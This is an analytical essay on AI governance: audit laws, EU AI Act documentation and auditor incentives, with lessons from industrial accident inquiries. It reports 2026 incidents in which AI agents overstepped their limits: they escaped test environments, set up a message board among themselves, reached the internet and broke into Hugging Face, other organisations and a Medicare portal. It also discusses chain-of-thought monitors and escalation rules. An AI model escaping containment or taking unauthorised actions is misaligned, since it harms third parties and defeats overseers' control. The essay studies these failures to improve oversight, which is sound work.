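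The largest difference is that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Researchers could study injuries because there were hundreds of comparable workplaces and people got hurt often enough to count. If a regulator inspected three of these AI companies and left three alone, differences between the companies would hide any effect of the inspections. Laws on AI audits and documentation are also too recent for anyone to know whether their effects fade after six years, as those of the planning laws did.

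Bank regulators face a similar shortage of cases, since large banks seldom fail and many of those in Haldane and Madouros's sample failed in the same crisis. A rule that predicted those failures might not predict later ones with different causes. AI regulators take the same risk if they base a simple limit on recent incidents.

Researchers could get larger samples by randomising teams within companies. A company with 200 teams using AI agents could let outside inspectors choose 100 of them at random, read their logs and talk to their engineers. It could compare how often agents in the two groups exceeded their permissions over the next year, using the same automatic measure for both. Engineers would talk to colleagues on other teams, so some of the benefit would probably spread to the uninspected group and make the inspections look less useful than they were.

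## What AI audit and documentation laws have produced

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers have since counted the audits that employers published, and the state's public auditor has tested how well the city enforces the law.

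### New York City's hiring audits

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The auditor measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum ratio, and according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers don't have to act on a bad result.

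*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These low counts don't necessarily mean that most of the employers broke the law, because some may fall outside it. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell which is true.

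The wording of New York City's AI hiring law makes it hard to tell why an employer has posted no audit. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If two employers score applicants with the same software, one that treats the score as the most important factor needs an audit, while one that says it gives more weight to interviews doesn't. Outsiders can't see how either employer weighs the score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement. An employer with no posted audit might also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have done the audit and chosen not to publish the results.

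*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, interprets the law as exempting employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. This gives a company a reason to put a person at the end of the process, however little that person contributes. If a recruiter accepts the software's ranking almost every time, the software is in effect making the decision, and the law should apply. But the company can still say that a human decides, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

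Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with poor ratios might help plaintiffs. That risk became clearer in December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to expressly allow claims over discriminatory effects, even without intent to discriminate. Unlike the audit law, the amendment also gives employers a reason to test and fix their tools.

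Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 distinct audits collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with bad results tended not to publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and the researchers found that this missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of the 20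 men and 5 of the 30 women among them, the true rates would be 60 of 120 men and 50 of 130 women. The ratio would then be 0.77, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Auditors had trouble getting information too. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

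### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published a review of two years of Local Law 144 enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes how the comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The small number of real complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

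The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the quality of their data. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they can't show how many others were ignoring the law.

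The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. *Null Compliance* attributes this reliance to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller's review found that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely carries them out. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools, from which it would learn more than from a published summary. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways to find violations without them.

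Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The firm was describing the department's work in general, so it is not yet clear whether hiring audits will improve.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. If people chose between applicants instead, hiring might have become fairer or less fair, because the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had biases of their own. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. A later law, New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026), orders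 a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much more for high-risk systems than one annual audit. Among other things, companies must document how the system works, manage its risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied how developers responded to these requirements at one AI startup, which makes software for training and supporting industrial workers. Its products weren't high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later ones were.

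Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them. They charted each proposal by its likely impact and effort.

The team welcomed the logging requirement because customers' error reports had often been incomplete and it already wanted a way to see what its AI had done. It installed an open-source tool that met the requirement and provided this record, and one engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." Other requirements needed little work because the product already met them. For example, its design made clear to users when they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to confirm and document this.

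The developers said technical documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance. They placed it and formal risk management in the high-effort, low-impact part of the chart, which the study calls the "Money Pit". They already looked for risks while testing and debugging, and they saw the formal process as rigid, disconnected from that work and meant for auditors. After the workshop, seven of the eight developers agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time.

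Evidence from one firm can show that developers may respond very differently to two requirements of the same law, but not how common either response is. Jarvers was studying his own colleagues, though an outside facilitator also took notes. The ratings also measure what developers thought a document would do for them. An outside investigator might need that document after a failure, but a developer who has never met such an investigator has had no chance to see its value.

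The startup also shows that a company can have a formal system that isn't part of its daily work. It already held an international certificate for responsible AI management, but according to the study, its AI governance before the workshop existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that others rarely read. The workshop took only 12 hours of staff time in total, and some participants said afterwards that they now saw an overlap between the law and their own aims. The researchers don't know how long that attitude will last once deadlines return, and they didn't measure whether the product became safer.

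### Moving deadlines and improvised approvals

Changing rules make compliance harder. The AI Act provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small firms, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that it was still unavailable 18 months after the Act became law. The startup had to choose between writing full documentation that it might not need and waiting for a form with no publication date.

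Larger firms faced a similar choice about the whole set of high-risk duties. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would take effect. On 27 July, an amending law came into force that postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

There was a case for delay, since the official technical standards for companies to follow were unfinished when Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos carried out their study. But a late postponement rewards companies that did nothing. If two banks use similar credit models and only one spends a year preparing, that bank may have safer lending, but it has paid for work the law didn't yet require. Both have learned that the next deadline may move too.

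American employers have to follow rules that differ between states and may not last. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes new rules or guidance from several states on AI in employment, and a White House plan for Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. A company that builds its hiring process around one state's rules may have to rebuild it, though the plan isn't binding and would leave states some consumer protection powers.

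In June 2026 the US government also began to restrict new AI models without any published standard. The administration made Anthropic withdraw public access to its newest model, Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member affiliated with OpenAI, argued that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become a licensing system, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected the officials to keep refusing licences until they had a standard, and doubted they could write a good one soon because few of them had experience with advanced AI.

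OpenAI had a direct interest in the outcome, although Ball says the essay doesn't give the company's views. He also accepts that the government's safety concerns are legitimate. His prediction was too pessimistic in one respect. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. But those negotiations support his complaint about unclear requirements, because they were private and a third company could not learn from them what it would have to do.

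Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such quick fixes to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency with lasting rules on testing and transparency. This would add formal structure, but companies would know the rules and whom to ask about them.

### When an approval goes stale

Settled rules can keep an approval in place after it no longer fits the system. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 article on a University of Oxford law blog, describes three ways this can happen while the records still show a valid approval. A company may approve a model to summarise documents, which staff later use to rank or screen them. Or it may introduce a tool to advise people, who come to defer to it until their sign-off is a formality. A vendor's update may also change how a system behaves without prompting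 a new review.

Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises on credit and passes its assessment when it goes live. Three weeks later, engineers update the documents it draws its answers from, and the share of answers containing invented information rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the chatbot, because the model itself hasn't changed and the update doesn't clearly count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. Erpenbach's examples are also hypothetical, so neither source shows how often approvals become outdated.

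Erpenbach wants boards to consider reopening an approval after an important model update, a change of vendor or a new connection to other software. At each review, the board would ask what the system now does, who relies on it and which decisions it influences. Reports to boards more often give the model's name, maker and training data, which may stay the same while the model's use changes.

A company could reopen dozens of approvals over ten years under one unchanged rule: "review the system again when its model, data or use changes". Stable governance would then mean settled rules about when to review a system again, rather than permanent approvals.

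But a broad trigger can lead to too many reviews. If the credit chatbot's documents change every day, a full review of each change would mean 365 reviews a year, and the reviewers would soon stop reading closely. Paul and Nandy propose graded responses. For the mildest signs of change, software repeats the safety tests within four hours. More serious signs also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and an unexpected new ability in the system leads to a full reassessment. The company has to set the boundaries well, because a dangerous change graded as mild will reach a person only if a test catches it.

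### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Some American lawmakers want outside auditors to check the most capable AI models. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a register of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit and require embedded evaluators. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon require developers of such models to hire independent auditors. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would require testing nationwide.

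An auditor that depends on its client for money has a reason to be lenient. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and if an agency refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient one. The government had approved these agencies, but they would have lost customers immediately by being strict, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten their survival.

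Scholl is responding to proposals such as one from Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom. Under his plan, the government would set safety outcomes and license organisations to check that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would separate the facts about a model from political decisions about what to do. He also argues that auditors would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and that bad ones could lose their licences. Scholl expects auditors to compete on speed and cost instead, since developers and many of their customers would be content with the minimum.

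The threat of losing a licence works only if the government notices bad audits. New York City requires employers to hire independent auditors, but the department that enforces this rule noticed only one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17. A state that licenses AI auditors could test them by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they report. Auditors would then have a reason to be thorough even if their clients didn't want them to be.

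Another remedy is to change who pays evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay them from a shared fund. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But Ramzanali and Lenhart write that a draft bill Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers would let companies pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

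A shared fund would not fully solve the problem, because evaluators also depend on companies for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the state's new laws, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". To address part of this problem, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to admit several groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff and leave them full control over what they publish.

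Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the audits. A regulator could keep some competition by assigning more work to auditors who find more planted faults, but auditors might then become good at finding little besides planted faults.

Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models just for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York's experience fits both views. Its requirement was weak, since employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and those that complied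 had no duty to act on the result.

### Automated compliance

Software can do some of this work for much less money. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the AI auditing firm Eticas.ai, describes a tool that streamlines audits under New York's law. Paul and Nandy have built a system with 43 automated checks for the EU AI Act. Some run before a company releases a new version of its AI system, and others while the system is in use. Each result goes into a record that an auditor can search by article of the Act.

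Many of these checks test what the AI system does. The software looks for bias by sending the system the same request several times, changing only a detail such as the person's sex, and comparing the answers on eight measures of tone and content. Other checks compare the number of cases waiting for human review with the reviewers' capacity, which could reveal that reviewers no longer have time to read what they approve.

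The Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy without giving a number, so the company has to choose one. Paul and Nandy's system records the number and the reason for it. A regulator can then dispute the choice, which is difficult if it appears only in an engineer's code. The company could still choose a measure that its AI system passes easily, and a regulator with few technical staff might not object.

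Paul and Nandy tested their system on two corporate products, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a content generator. They report that it found everything a manual expert audit had found, including three violations serious enough to bring penalties, with about 75% less labour. They evaluated their own system, and matching an expert audit doesn't show that the software would catch anything the experts missed or that the products became safer.

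The saving would matter most to firms like the startup, whose managers could spare only 90 minutes. But as documents become easier to produce, they reveal less about the care that went into them. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) makes this argument about the comments that companies and citizens send to US agencies on proposed rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so it suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. AI can now produce expert-sounding comments for almost nothing. Broughel warns that agencies may start to discount all comments, which would give well-informed people less reason to write.

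Compliance documents could also become weaker evidence of effort. A careful 40-page risk assessment once suggested that somebody had spent days thinking about the system, though they might have copied the previous year's. If a language model can write one in a few minutes, a regulator can learn very little from its length and polish.

Test results keep their value better, as long as someone else can repeat the tests. If automation cuts a 200-hour expert audit by 75%, the company could use some of the 150 hours saved to help an outside tester run the system on cases that are new to both its developers and its compliance software.

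## What accident and incident investigations found

After a serious accident, official investigators can usually read private records and question the people involved, which New York's hiring auditors seldom could. They can then work out why the existing procedures didn't prevent the accident. There may have been no procedure for the danger, or staff may have ignored the procedure or completed it mechanically. Or somebody may have known about the problem, but the information never reached anyone who could act on it. The remedy depends on the cause. A new form may help if nobody was required to check a valve, but it probably won't if staff were already ignoring a form about that valve.

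### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, published the report of his public inquiry in 1990.

The platform had a permit-to-work system. Maintenance crews needed a signed permit before starting a job, and operators had to know about unfinished work before they used the equipment. That day a crew had removed a safety valve connected to one of two pumps and put a metal cover over the opening. In the evening the other pump stopped. The night shift tried to start the first pump, apparently without knowing that the valve was missing. Cullen concluded that gas liquids had most likely leaked from the cover and exploded.

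Cullen found that staff habitually departed from the written permit system. For example, supervisors left permits on a desk at the end of a shift instead of going through them with the operators. The system also had gaps. Nothing reliably linked the permit for the valve to the permit for the pump, and staff kept suspended permits in an office away from the control room.

This is strong evidence for procedures, because with a working permit system the night shift would have known about the valve in time. Another form would have helped little, since the crew already ignored the existing one. The managers needed to know how staff were using the system. A worker had died on the platform ten months earlier in an accident that exposed weaknesses in permits and handovers, but senior managers took the absence of complaints as a sign that all was well. Government inspectors visited the platform in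 June 1988, and Cullen considered their inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. An inspector who watched a shift handover might have seen the problem.

Staff applied another precaution more widely than needed. They switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps couldn't suck a diver into an inlet. An earlier audit had recommended doing this only when divers were near the inlets. On the night of the fire, the pumps were on manual and nobody could reach them, although the explosion may have disabled the system anyway.

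The software team could rely less on handovers if its tools blocked data migrations from starting while the backup was marked as under repair. An engineer would still have to mark it, but the night shift would not have to find a piece of paper.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded in his 2009 review that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's design had put fuel dangerously close to heat for decades.

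The Nimrod had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. Cullen had recommended safety cases for offshore platforms after Piper Alpha, and the Nimrod inquiry later criticised the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

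Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and hadn't made this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. The assessors had seriously underestimated the fire risk in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

All three organisations went through the procedure but treated it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave traced this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The assumption also made the organisations poor checks on one another, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to examine someone else's proof closely.

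He thought the safety case had been the best chance to prevent the accident, because a careful one would have exposed the hazard. He therefore recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. A board reviewing an AI company's safety case could apply this by asking to see the unresolved hazards before the conclusion.

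### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the foam had breached the heat-resistant edge of the wing.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, and some of them wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board identified three requests for images. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission managers, so it looked less urgent to the managers. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She didn't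 ask the damage team, and she ended the effort when nobody confirmed a requirement.

The engineers had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the images that might have shown the damage. Ham, who could have acted on their concern, knew about the foam but not how worried they were, partly because they had not requested the images through NASA's formal channel.

NASA had also ignored some of its own rules. Its managers were supposed to meet every day during a mission, but they met five times in 16 days. The design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could damage the shuttle, but it had shed foam on most of the flights NASA had pictures of. Because those shuttles returned safely, managers had begun to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

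Pictures might not have saved the crew. A later NASA analysis found that another shuttle could perhaps have reached them in time, but only with a rushed and risky launch. The Board still recommended requiring photographs of every shuttle in orbit. This new procedure would have let engineers get the pictures without having to persuade anyone that they needed them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

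In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when agents in the tests escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists weaknesses in escalating early warnings as one of the causes. OpenAI published a longer technical report with a chronology the same day.

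In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software distribution service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

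On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. After Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

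Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The two failures need different remedies. On 5 July the leaders lacked a fact that colleagues had known for weeks, much as Ham had. On 27 June the responders had the important fact and judged that the test could continue. More logs might not have changed their minds, but a rule that unauthorised communication between agents stops a test would have required them to stop it.

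OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring software, which scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favourable. While investigating, OpenAI used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't say how well the June version would have done. An alert also doesn't guarantee a decision to stop, as the one on 27 June shows.

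OpenAI left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, so using them would have defeated the purpose of the measurement. But this reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person.

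### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they did not. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

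So a procedure was missing, and it would have taken little effort. Nobody had read the evidence either. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic had spent much of that spring tightening its safeguards elsewhere. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could cheat on. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A company can work hard on safety and still leave a gap in an area that nobody in particular is responsible for watching.

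During the training checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so models kept training in those environments. Anthropic suspects that training of this kind contributed to the July incidents but hasn't confirmed it.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a test. Checking for an open internet connection would not have prevented it, because the Institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Preventing it would have required clear limits on what the model could do online, and someone or something to stop the model when it exceeded them.

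### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system that held no sensitive personal records. The agent saw some files that weren't public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

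Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to show how slowly the government learned of the incident. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

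| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's search |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia from 11 September, then other agencies |

Services Australia had the authority to act, and it took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, between five and six days after the email arrived. By then the weakness had stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Press coverage has emphasised the nine days, but the prime minister's office wasn't going to repair the portal.

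Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. He said the company had learned to notify people through the right channels, even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Like Rocha's request, the email went to an address whose readers had no particular reason to treat it as urgent.

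Services Australia's staff seem to have followed their procedures. They checked the inbox daily, confirmed that the weakness was real and rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable given what the agent had seen. But the rating covered only the harm to the portal, and ministers wanted to know that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system by itself.

As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay after the company found the incident. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within three days of recording the incident, the government could have learned of it at least 26 days earlier. To find it sooner, OpenAI would have had to search earlier, and searches are expensive. The week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review records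 of possible incidents. Information Age reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Matching the remedies to the causes

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their technology and procedures after the July incidents. The table lists the main changes and the cause each one addresses.

| Cause | What OpenAI added | What Anthropic added |
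|---|---|---|
| The test environment wasn't sealed | Stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network controls for risky work | Stronger isolation for risky tests, and a check of the configuration before each evaluation |
| Nobody was watching these tests closely | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluations with its most capable models | An automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
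| Staff saw warnings but didn't act | Rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run | Stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training environments |
| Models faced tasks they couldn't complete | Training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for help | A request that outside testers confirm each task is solvable |
| Models went beyond the task | Training to stay within the original task and permissions | Prompts that state what is off limits |

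The row about impossible tasks shows how a technical finding can lead to a useful procedure. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, which suggests that agents looked for outside help mostly when they were stuck. Checking beforehand that a task has a solution takes some work, but it removes a known reason for agents to seek outside help.

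In similarly specific new advice on prompts, Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that has been told it has no access, but does, may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the exercise. The instruction not to access the internet applies whether or not the model has access.

OpenAI's most important procedural change may be to the burden of proof. When one of its monitors raises a severe alert, the responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they do not, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden on Columbia's engineers, who had to prove that something was wrong. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the responders could not have let the test continue simply because they saw no need to stop it.

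How well this works depends on how often the alerts are false. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts a day and 19 are false. Responders who follow the rule could spend up to ten hours a day on them, and they will be tempted to call an alert false after a glance, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. OpenAI could check for this by sending its responders simulated alerts with known answers.

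Neither company has published results showing that its changes prevent such incidents. Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, all the remedies in the table are plausibly connected to a cause, but that does not show that they work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, and that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

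### Process or engineering?

Governments have responded mainly with plans for new duties. In November 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Until then, companies could choose whether to tell those affected, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal requirement. The announcement went further than the recommendation behind it, which was that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

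One criticism of laws like this is that they regulate how a company is organised, while the causes of the incidents were technical. The agents escaped through software flaws and an open connection, and they had probably learned some of their persistence in training. A reporting deadline does not fix these problems. Anthropic found evidence that training matters when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This shows that bad training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

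Organisational process determines whether the engineering gets done and where it is applied. OpenAI had already built a monitor that could probably have caught its agents, but it hadn't connected the monitor to these tests. Anthropic knew how to check whether a machine can reach the internet. To prevent its incident, or at least stop it sooner, each company needed someone responsible for asking whether the known safeguards covered this kind of work, rather than a scientific discovery.

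This reply is convincing for the failures of summer 2026, but it doesn't justify every law about process. A law requiring each company to have an incident response plan would have changed nothing at OpenAI, which had one. A requirement to monitor every test of a model's hacking ability would have come closer to addressing the cause. Australia's proposals partly follow this approach, because Albanese's planned regulator would oversee security controls during development and run its own evaluations of models. The criticism will also become stronger if agents learn to get past correctly installed monitors, because better organisation could not then make up for missing engineering.

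### What inquiries can't show

Inquiries examine only failures, so they can make a harmless lapse look like a cause. Suppose investigators study ten accidents on oil platforms and find that the permit was incomplete in eight of them. To tell whether incomplete permits made accidents more likely, they would also need to know how many jobs without accidents had incomplete permits. If there were 10,000 jobs in total and 8,000 had incomplete permits, the accident rate was 0.1% whether the permit was incomplete (8 in 8,000) or complete (2 in 2,000). If only 2,000 jobs had incomplete permits, the rates were 0.4% (8 in 2,000) and 0.025% (2 in 8,000), so jobs with incomplete permits were 16 times as likely to end in an accident.

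Cullen's conclusion doesn't depend on such a comparison, because he could trace how the missing information led to the leak. He did have to infer part of the sequence, because many of the people who knew what had happened were dead. An inquiry can show that this kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how many hours a company should spend on permits.

Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting how many runs it examined. It found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The true rate may be higher, because the review missed a batch that contained another incident. The figure also does not measure how well any safeguard worked, because in most runs the model may never have tried to reach anything outside the test.

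The AI incidents that outsiders know about also come from companies that searched their records and published what they found. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. A company that has reported no incidents may have safer agents or may not have searched its records.

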